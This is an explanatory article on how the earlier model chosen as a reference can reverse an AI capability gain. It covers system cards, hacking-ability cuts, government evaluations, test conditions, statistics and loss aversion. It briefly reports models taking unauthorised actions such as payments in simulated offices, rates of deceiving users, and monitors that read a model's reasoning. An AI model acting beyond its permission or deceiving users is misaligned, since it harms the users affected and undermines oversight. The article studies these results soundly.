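# Which earlier model an AI capability gain is measured against, and when the choice reverses the result

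## What a capability gain is measured against

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability gain is the difference between a new model's score on a test and another model's score on the same test. Developers publish these differences when they release a model, and outsiders read them as a sign of how fast AI is advancing. The comparison model may be the developer's previous one, a competitor's current one, or the best model from a few years ago. The same score can be a gain over one of these models and a drop from another.

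### Scores and system cards

The scores come from benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for an ability nobody can measure directly. Its example is GSM8K, a set of word problems from school mathematics used to measure mathematical reasoning over several steps. The task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, so an answer earns credit only if it is identical to the correct one. A model that solves 700 out of 1,000 such problems scores 70%.

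Strictly, a score describes how a model did on those problems. Whether it also describes the model's reasoning depends on how well the problems represent reasoning, which Bean and colleagues call construct validity. They warn that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Bengio and colleagues likewise conclude that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. In a January 2026 notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that automated benchmarks are common and convenient for evaluators who lack time or expertise, but cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. These limits also apply to differences between scores, so a ten-point gain on a poor proxy may mean very little.

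Developers publish many of these scores in system cards, documents released with a model to report its tests and safety measures. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, collects its cards on its *Deployment safety* web page and says they contain evaluation results, the risks it measures and the steps it takes to improve. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, publishes short summaries of its cards, with results on honesty, political even-handedness, resistance to hijacking by hidden instructions, and the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

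Nearly all of these results are comparisons with another model. A table near the start of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) pairs each new model with the older one it succeeds, and OpenAI says it compares them "to understand the progression of safety". That purpose is sensible, but a reader with a different one, such as choosing between OpenAI's model and another developer's, would need a different comparison.

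### Improved over what?

The word "improved" implies a comparison, even when the writer doesn't say with what. Advertising regulators faced this problem long before AI developers did. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2015), the US Federal Trade Commission considers a firm that advertises bathroom tiles with "20% more recycled content". A customer could take this to mean more than the firm's previous tiles or more than competitors' tiles. The Commission advises the firm either to have evidence for both readings or to make clear which one it means.

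An AI model's capability gain is measured against a reference model, whose score is subtracted from the new model's score or compared with it in some other way. If the new model scores *s* and the reference model scores *r*, the capability gain is *s* − *r*, which can be negative. All the reference models in one report or decision make up its reference set.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 70 out of 100 on a test. Its predecessor, the developer's earlier model that it follows or replaces, scored 60. A rival model that another developer offers at the same time scores 78. The new model's gain is +10 against the predecessor and −8 against the rival.

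These two figures are both correct because they compare the new model with different models, the first with its predecessor and the second with a rival. An engineer who wants to know whether the developer has made progress since its last model needs the +10. A customer who wants the best model available needs the −8, and can ignore the predecessor's score of 60 if they have never used that model. The figures seem to contradict each other when the reference model is left out, so that "+10 against our previous model" becomes "better" and "−8 against the rival" becomes "worse".

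A sign reversal occurs when the same result is positive against one reference model and negative against another. This happens whenever the new model's score lies between the two reference scores, which are 60 and 78 in the example. A score of 65 would give +5 and −13, while a score of 80 would give +20 and +2. The two gains always differ by 18 points, the difference between the reference scores, whatever the new model scores.

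A developer that is catching up with a competitor will produce a sign reversal with each release until it draws level, because each new model beats its predecessor but still trails the competitor's. A reversal can also occur when both comparisons are with rivals. In the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reports that its model scored 65.7% on a coding test, above one American model at 58.2% and below another at 66.4%. The models can even come from a single company. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed under pressure more often than its larger sibling Opus 5.5, but less often than its own predecessor, Sonnet 5.

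The new model is better than its predecessor and worse than the rival whichever units are used. The step from 60 to 70 is 10 points, which is 17% more correct answers or 25% fewer mistakes (30 instead of 40). Against the rival, the new model is 8 points down, which is 10% fewer correct answers or 36% more mistakes. A writer can choose the units that make a difference look most impressive. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a rug with "50% more recycled content than before" whose recycled fibre had gone from 2% to 3%. But a gain becomes a shortfall only when the reference model changes.

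The example assumes that all three models took the same test under the same conditions and that the differences are too large to be due to chance. Neither assumption is safe in practice. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Developers have more references to choose from than the two in the example. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four kinds of baseline that companies might use to judge the risk of a new model: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date (the models of 2023, say), the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. A developer can also use several at once. In the opening summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic presents the model as an upgrade to Sonnet 4.6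 but says that it "does not advance our capability frontier", because Anthropic already had more capable models in its larger classes.

### Sign reversal and order reversal

A sign reversal leaves the ranking of the models alone. In the example the rival is first, the new model second and the predecessor last, and this stays true whichever score one subtracts. Taking the same number away from two scores cannot change which of them is larger:

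(70 − *r*) − (78 − *r*) = −8, for every value of *r*.

Order reversal, by contrast, occurs when changing the reference or reference set changes which of two models ranks higher. The equation rules this out as long as each model has one fixed score and everyone subtracts the same reference from every score. If either condition fails, order reversal becomes possible.

The simplest way to reverse the order of two models is to measure each against a different reference. Suppose the rival, which scored 78, replaced an older model that scored 74. The rival's gain over its predecessor is then 4 points, while the new model's is 10. The new model would come first in a list of the most improved models, but the rival would come first in any list that used the same reference for both. Both lists would be correct, but a buyer who mistook the first for the second would buy the weaker model.

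The choice of reference can also reverse a result when the scores themselves depend on it. Some benchmarks score a model by how often a judge prefers its answers to those of one fixed model, called the anchor model, rather than by how many answers are correct. Replacing the anchor changes what every model is compared with, so scores can shift by different amounts and the ranking may change.

A reader can resolve a sign reversal by asking for the three scores. An order reversal can be harder to resolve because the disagreement is about which model is better, and sometimes no plain scores exist to settle it.

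### When a higher score is bad news

A higher score is undesirable on tests of abilities that most people would prefer a widely available model to lack, such as breaking into computer systems or knowing how to make a biological weapon.

Whether a gain is good news depends on what the test measures. Suppose the same scores of 60, 70 and 78 came from a test of hacking. The +10 would be bad news, because it would mean that the new model is more useful to a criminal than the model it replaces. The −8 would mean that a criminal could already do better with the rival. That is some reassurance, but how much is disputed, in a debate about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond a stated baseline.

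Developers treat high scores of this kind as a reason for caution. OpenAI treated the reasoning model in GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry and turned on the corresponding safeguards to limit harmful use, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if it could give substantial help in making one to a person with only basic technical training. When Anthropic releases a model that it treats as meeting this threshold, it includes filters to block such help.

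A threshold like this is a fixed level of ability, so in principle it needs no reference model. In practice, comparisons with other models can still decide whether a model has reached it. When Anthropic assessed whether its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 reached a higher threshold, for developing new biological weapons, it estimated that Haiku 5.5 was well below three of its other models in this area. Those three had not reached the threshold, so Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 had not either.

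Developers sometimes lower a model's score on purpose. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It planned to let anyone download the model and, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), did not want such a release to push the frontier of hacking ability further. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts and 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3.

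Hacking ability therefore fell by 9.5 points compared with a model that Moonshot never released, but rose by 47.7 points compared with the model its users had before. Both comparisons are fair. Calling the gain "unwelcome" also needs some care, because people who defend software have to find its flaws too, and Moonshot argued that open models help organisations inspect and secure their own systems.

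### What the example leaves open

A new model that scores 70 is 10 points above a reference of 60 and 8 points below a reference of 78. Anyone who knows all three scores knows the full result. The choice of reference doesn't change what the model can do, but it might change how people value the result. People may weigh a shortfall more heavily than a gain of the same size, a tendency known as loss aversion. If the −8 then outweighs the +10 in someone's judgement, a real improvement could count as a loss. Can conflicting references therefore reverse the value of an improvement as well as its description?

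The developer usually knows all three scores, or could find them out, and chooses which to print. A reader who sees only 60 and 70 will see an advance, while one who sees only 70 and 78 will see a model in second place. On a test of hacking, the same choice can make a release look like a new danger or like it adds nothing to what already exists. A further, practical question is what developers should state about the models they compare with, both in their reports and when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

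## Which models reports compare with, and what makes the comparison fair

Developers compare a new model with its predecessors, rivals, human performance, models from an earlier date, and altered versions of itself. A single document can switch between these references from one table to the next. A difference between two models is meaningful only if both took the same test in the same way.

### The references in use

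Sometimes a model has no immediate predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, but no model called GPT-5.3 Thinking exists, so the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline. On a test of whether a model avoids accidentally destroying users' data, the card instead compares GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 model for programming. The new model did about as well.

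OpenAI also notes that the older models' scores come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. Developers can update a model without renaming it. Suppose a model scored 60 at launch, an update raised its score to 64, and its successor scores 70. The successor's gain is 6 points over the current version and 10 points over the launch version. The 6-point gain is more useful to someone deciding whether to switch. But anyone who adds up the gains from one system card to the next will miss the 4 points that came from the update.

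Going back a version or two further can change the sign. OpenAI tests whether a second model can detect misbehaviour by reading the written reasoning of the first, a property it calls monitorability. GPT-5.4 Thinking was slightly better than GPT-5.2 Thinking in this respect and somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking, which started the series. Someone who looked only at the main baseline would have seen a small improvement and missed the longer decline. (Some of that decline may not be real. OpenAI looked at the two groups of tests where GPT-5.4 Thinking had dropped most, and suspects that the grading was at fault.)

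OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) makes most of its safety comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous top model. A few tables add GPT-5.5 or the smaller GPT-5.6 models. For dangerous biology, the card also uses references other than OpenAI's earlier models.

One baseline is human performance. OpenAI had 12 experts with PhDs answer questions about what had gone wrong in laboratory procedures, and used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as a rough threshold. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%. The size of its lead depends on the percentile chosen. The lead would be at least as large against the median expert, but it would shrink or disappear against the best one.

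Reports also compare models with specialised software. In one test, models predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly, a skill that could help people design viruses. A simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so Astra was far ahead of the free tool but no better than Sol.

OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of the model, because it has trained the ordinary one to refuse many requests in this area. One version can score below an earlier model and the other above it. On a test of predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.42, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.43 and the helpful-only Astra 0.45. All three were far below OpenAI's threshold of 0.75, so the choice of version did not affect whether Astra reached it, but only the helpful-only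 version would have reached a threshold of 0.44.

Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with different safeguards. The difference between their scores on a hacking test would measure how much the safeguards block, not progress since an earlier model. Anthropic compared the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with Claude Opus 4.8, from another class of its models, and found a similarly low level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users.

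Moonshot compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with different models depending on who made the test. On public benchmarks it compares the model with American rivals, even where it loses. For example, the model scored 92.7% on rebuilding three-dimensional objects as design code, against 96.2% and 95.9% for two rivals (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). On several of its in-house tests, Moonshot compares the model with its predecessor, Kimi K3. The new model scored 61.2 on long programming tasks, up from 55.95, and its share of false claims on a deliberately difficult set of prompts fell from 23.4% to 8.3%. Those results show that the model improved, but not whether a competitor would have done better.

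### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score is measured against

Moonshot's in-house hacking test is an exception, since the company published three references for it. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. According to Maier, a task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts.

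| Reference model | Reference score | Gain of Kimi K3.1 Pro (81.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | +47.7 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% | −9.5 points |

The 90.5% comes from a separate version that Moonshot trained with the security-related material left in, not from an earlier stage of the released model. Moonshot had found that hacking ability rose steadily with further training, and traced this to security content in the general training data and security exercises in the later training. It removed both from the released model's training.

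Of the three comparisons, only the one with the uncut version isolates the effect of the cuts. Kimi K3.1 Pro also had much more training than Kimi K3, so the 47.7-point gain reflects both the training and the cuts. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, from 33.3% to 90.5%. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. They also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Maier calls the result "more modest than the framing suggests", which seems right if the aim was to make the model bad at hacking.

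Moonshot's narrower aim was to avoid pushing the frontier with a downloadable model, so the most relevant reference is another downloadable model. Constantin reports that, by Moonshot's count, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. The uncut version of Moonshot's model would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's, and the released version scored 4.7 points below it, so the cuts, though small, reversed the one comparison that Moonshot's principle depends on. Moonshot also said that the released model trails closed models that have been public for at least three months.

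All of this rests on one test that Moonshot ran on its own model. In July 2026 two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32%. This is close to the 33.3% from Moonshot's test only by coincidence, and the scores can't be mixed because the tests use different flaws and different scoring. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not fully take over the target in any of the benchmark's 41 tasks.

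### A five-point lead that lasted about a week

A rival's new model can make a developer's published comparison out of date within days. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and in its 11 November newsletter Epoch gave the model a record score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November Epoch had also scored the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

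Fable 5.2 was therefore 5 points ahead of the best rival on release and about level with the best rival eight days later, though its own score hadn't changed. It still led GPT-6 Astra by 5 points, but that lead was irrelevant to a customer choosing a model on 18 November. A report that claims a lead over all rivals needs to name them and give the date of the comparison.

The 5-point lead also depends on when one looks up GPT-6 Astra's score. An earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee), gives it 166 and Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 by November. Most likely, Epoch re-estimated its scores as more results came in. Subtracting GPT-6 Astra's earlier score of 166 from Fable 5.2's 174 would give a lead of 8 points, which is 60%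 too large.

A single index also hides differences between kinds of work. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 2 points overall but trailed it by 3 on software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra shows a similar pattern on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in areas such as chip design, law and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* but judged it bad at software engineering.

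For many users, the most useful comparison is with the model they already pay for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, did not expect Fable 5.2 to be appreciably better than the cheaper-class Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and thought it would be worth using mainly for very hard or long tasks. But Fable 5.2 cost considerably less than its predecessor, Fable 5.1, and produced text up to 30% faster. Users of Fable 5.1 therefore had reasons to upgrade that a capability score would not show.

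Both leaders look weaker when compared with people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including these two, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models of October scored 65% on average. They point out that benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier AI rather than compare AI with people. A model can therefore set a record on such a benchmark and still do a job worse than the person now doing it.

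### How a government evaluator picks its references

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, tests Chinese models and publishes their results alongside those of American models. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is a useful example because CAISI explains most of its choices. CAISI (2026) ran nine benchmarks and listed scores for three American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

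CAISI also combined the scores into a rating for each model, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its published scale, an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rating was 800, Opus 4.6's was 999 and GPT-5.5's was 1,260. So on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should succeed about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 more than nine times in ten.

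Few readers know how large a gap in rating points is, so CAISI also expresses it as time. It uses the trend among the best American models to estimate how long ago they were at a Chinese model's level. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own technical report had put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its report. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek, and DeepSeek had no chance to train on two of them. The gap was widest on tests absent from DeepSeek's report. On PortBench, for instance, where models translate programs into another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On the three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was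 ahead by 1 to 5 points, so a developer could change which model came out ahead by choosing which group of tests to report, without misstating any score.

CAISI has interests too. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US Secretary of Commerce said it showed that "American AI dominates" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). An evaluator that commits to benchmarks in advance can't pick them by their results, but it can still pick tests that it expects to suit one side. Outsiders also can't repeat some of CAISI's tests, because they are private.

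CAISI needed a different reference to compare cost. Finding that a weaker model is cheaper than a stronger one is not very informative, so CAISI removed American models that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. On the tasks that both models solved, DeepSeek's model was cheaper in five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The result was the opposite in September 2025, when one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

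The earlier model that a new one matches can also depend on the ability tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was about level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall but with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in hacking. Z.ai, the developer, had placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

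The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was less specific about which models it compared against. Its text names GLM-5.2 but refers to the American models only as a group, "the most cyber-capable U.S. models." On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 8 points above GLM-5.2 and about 44 points below the leading American models, which averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the American group reached 28.5. The names of the American models hardly matter when the gaps are this large, but they would if the gaps were smaller, because a model can score below a group's average and still beat some of its members.

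### The same test under the same conditions

A score depends on the model, the test and how the evaluator ran it. If the new model and the reference model were tested under different conditions, the difference between their scores reflects both the capability gain and the change in conditions.

A benchmark can change while keeping the same name. OpenAI changed how it scored ExploitBench between its cards for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which raised scores slightly overall. Subtracting Sol's old score from Astra's new one would count the effect of this change as progress. Results on the same benchmark can differ even within one organisation. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July assessment, but 24% in the joint test of Kimi K3 two weeks later. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is 8 points using the later score and almost 11 using the earlier one.

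Old tests also tend to favour new models, because a newer model is more likely to have seen the answers in training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI thinks this may be too high. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, which is stronger evidence of a real gain than the perfect score.

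The scoring rule can determine whether a new model shows a gain or a loss. HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, tends to reward longer answers because they have more chances to include what the graders want. On the unadjusted scores, GPT-6 Astra got 56.9, which is 1.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol but 1.5 points below the older GPT-5.5. However, GPT-5.5's answers averaged 2,313 characters and Astra's only 1,760. OpenAI adjusts for length by subtracting 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers. After the adjustment, Astra has 58.3, GPT-5.6 Sol has 57.0 and GPT-5.5 has 56.5, so Astra now leads GPT-5.5 by 1.8 points. The adjustment is reasonable, but a reader who values long answers could reasonably prefer the unadjusted scores.

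Models that act as agents need a harness, the software that lets them run programs, open files and take many steps in a row. A good harness can raise a score without any change to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card for the predecessor, compares scores from different harnesses. On one programming benchmark, Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own harness and took most rivals' scores from the official leaderboard, though it also reported Kimi K3's score of 67.3 in a harness from that leaderboard. On another, it ran Kimi K3 in its own harness but used each rival's best score from any harness, which favors the rivals. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Maier found a mixture of leaderboard scores, figures from other companies' publications and Moonshot's own runs. Moonshot also gave rivals zero on some tasks because they had looked up the answers online. Maier thinks this rule is reasonable but notes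 that it benefited the model of the company applying it.

Even the wording of the prompt can affect a comparison. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a short prompt from Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. The five models CAISI compared were within 4 points of one another on each of these tests, so leaving out the prompt could have moved GLM-5.2 from the middle of the group to last place.

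Reasoning effort is harder to equalise. Many models have a setting for how long they think before answering, and a developer can run its own model at the highest one, as Moonshot did. One solution is to compare what models can do with the same amount of thinking. CAISI gave every model the same limit per task, which was one million tokens (short pieces of words) on PortBench and half a million on a test of repairing software. Another is to compare the best each model can do, using whichever setting suits it best, which isn't always the highest. Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5 to say that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". The gain can also differ between settings. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the improvement was especially large when the models had little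 time to think.

A model can appear to improve only because it was given more attempts at each task. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent. With three attempts, it fails a task only if all three fail, which happens one time in eight, so it scores 87.5%. A developer that compared this with the same model's single-attempt score would find a 37.5-point improvement. Giving two models more attempts can also shrink a real difference between them. Under the same assumptions, models that score 50% and 60% with one attempt score 87.5% and 93.6% with three, so the gap falls from 10 points to about 6.

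Evaluators also have to decide whether to leave safeguards on. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with the developers' outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden what the models could do. It tested how well the safeguards worked on the versions the public gets. Each choice fits its purpose, but the results can't be combined, because a hacking score with safeguards off is higher than the public could easily get from a closed American model. With a downloadable model, people can remove the safeguards themselves.

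OpenAI measured how often two models did something harmful in simulated offices, such as making an unauthorised payment. Without instructions on when to ask the user for permission, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 18.8% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%, an improvement of 15.4 points. With those instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, an improvement of 5 points. The gap shrank because the instructions already prevented many of Sol's harmful actions.

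Building a test from the reference model's mistakes biases the comparison against that model. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail 100 out of 10,000 prompts, and 20 of these failures are the same. The two models are equally good, but on a test made of the old model's 100 failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 80%. A test made of the new model's failures would give the opposite result. Several of OpenAI's safety tests are somewhat like this. OpenAI built some from conversations in which its existing models were not yet responding well, and others from attacks it had designed to work on earlier models. It says that low scores for the older models are expected on such attacks. These tests can show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but they are a poor way to estimate how much safer a model has become overall.

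### Understated baselines

Running the older model again takes more work than copying its reference score, and it only helps if the evaluator does it well. A 2025 example of the risk comes from research on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. These papers usually compare the trained model with the same model before the extra training. If the evaluation understates the earlier model's score, the training looks more effective than it is.

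*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) re-examines seven widely shared papers that claimed improvements in reasoning. In most of them, the reported score of the original model was far below the score that its developer or other evaluators had obtained. Researchers had used unsuitable settings, set too short a limit on answers, or marked correct answers wrong because they were in an unexpected format. Training then raised the score partly by teaching the model to use the right format. Several reported gains were really losses, because the trained model did worse than the original had done in a proper test.

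A comparison can be unfair without any dishonesty. Researchers spend months getting their new model to perform well, and may spend only an afternoon on the reference model. A company about to launch a product faces the same temptation. One simple check is to reproduce the developer's published score, as CAISI did on a science benchmark before comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models, to make sure its set-up was working properly.

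### When a difference has no clear sign

Even in a fair comparison, the measured gain depends on which questions are in the test. Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and the new model gets 350 right (70%) while the reference gets 340 (68%), a gain of 2 points. With a different 500 questions of the same kind, the gain might have been 5 points, or −1.

Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a result. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is

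√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, so here it runs from −3.7 to 7.7 points. It includes zero, which means that the data don't settle which of the models is better.

This calculation ignores something useful, which is that both models answered the same questions. A question that is easy for one is usually easy for the other, and the questions on which they agree can't favour either of them. Suppose they disagree on 50 questions, with the new model right on 30 of these and the reference right on 20. The standard error now depends on the share of disagreements, 50 out of 500 or 0.10:

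√((0.10 − 0.02²) / 500) ≈ 0.014.

The interval shrinks to half its width, between −0.8 and 4.8 points, but still includes zero. If the pattern stayed the same, the evaluator would need about 960 questions to exclude zero with this paired method, and about 4,100 with the unpaired one.

The paired method needs both models' answers to every question. A score copied from a leaderboard or a rival's system card doesn't include those answers, which is another reason to run the reference model again.

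Many published gaps are smaller than 2 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 0.7 points below Opus 5.5 on its headline coding test, and chance could easily have put it ahead instead. If the two models got different results on a tenth of the tasks, it would take about 7,800 tasks to be confident that a gap of this size wasn't chance, but the software-repair test that CAISI uses has 489.

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 include standard errors, so readers can do this calculation themselves. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% (standard error 4.5 points) and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 43.8% (standard error 5.4). The unpaired interval for GLM-5.2's gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from about −16 to 12 points, so either model could be better. GPT-5.5 scored 78.0% on the same test, 36 points above GLM-5.2, give or take about 10.

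## Whether conflicting references can reverse the value of an improvement

Suppose someone compares the new model's score of 70 in the example with both its predecessor's 60 and the rival's 78, and counts each point of shortfall twice as much as a point of gain. The 8 points below the rival then count as 16, which outweighs the 10 points above the predecessor, so the overall verdict is negative. But the old model does even worse by the same standard, so the verdict doesn't mean this person would rather have kept it.

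Conflicting references can therefore make a better model look bad, but they can't by themselves make it look worse than the model it improves on. That reversal can happen only if the references change between verdicts, the newer model is better at one ability but worse at another, or the ability is unwelcome.

### A value function with several references

In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles. It holds that people judge an outcome by how far it is above or below a reference point, such as their current wealth, and that they weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1991) applies the same idea to consumers choosing between products, where there is no gamble. This is closer to comparing AI models whose scores are already known.

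The theory describes these judgements with a value function, *v*. The simplest version counts a gain at face value and multiplies a shortfall by a number *L*:

*v*(*x*) = *x* if *x* is zero or more, and *v*(*x*) = *L* × *x* if *x* is negative.

Here *x* is the model's score minus the reference score. Someone with an *L* of 1 weighs gains and losses equally. Someone with an *L* above 1 is loss averse, and someone with an *L* below 1 weighs gains more than losses.

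To handle several references at once, one can add up the values:

*V*(*s*) = the sum of *v*(*s* − *r*) over every reference score *r*.

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) is a precedent for comparing one outcome with many references. It takes people's recent expectations as the reference point. A person who is unsure what will happen has several expectations, and the model compares the actual outcome with all of them, as Pagel explains in *Prospective Gain-Loss Utility*. Adding up comparisons with a predecessor and a rival is a bigger assumption, since a person might look at only one of the two, and experiments are needed to find out what people do. But the sum is the natural place to look for a reversal because the two comparisons can change it in opposite directions.

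For the new model in the example,

*V*(70) = *v*(10) + *v*(−8) = 10 − 8*L*.

This is negative once *L* exceeds 1.25. With *L* = 2 it is −6.

The verdict is positive if the new model has closed more than *L*/(1 + *L*) of the gap between the two references, which is half the gap for *L* = 1 and two thirds for *L* = 2. The new model in the example has closed 10 points of an 18-point gap, or 56%, so its verdict is positive when *L* = 1 but negative when *L* = 2, where it would need to score more than 72. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on its headline coding test, which is 91% of the way from one American rival's 58.2% to another's 66.4%. With *L* = 2, its verdict is 7.5 − 2 × 0.7 = +6.1.

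### How large the loss-aversion coefficient is

For decades, many economists used an *L* of 2.25, which comes from a 1992 study by Tversky and Kahneman in which 25 graduate students chose between lotteries with no real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence. It combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. So 2 is a reasonable round number for *L*, and at 1.955 the new model's value is −5.6.

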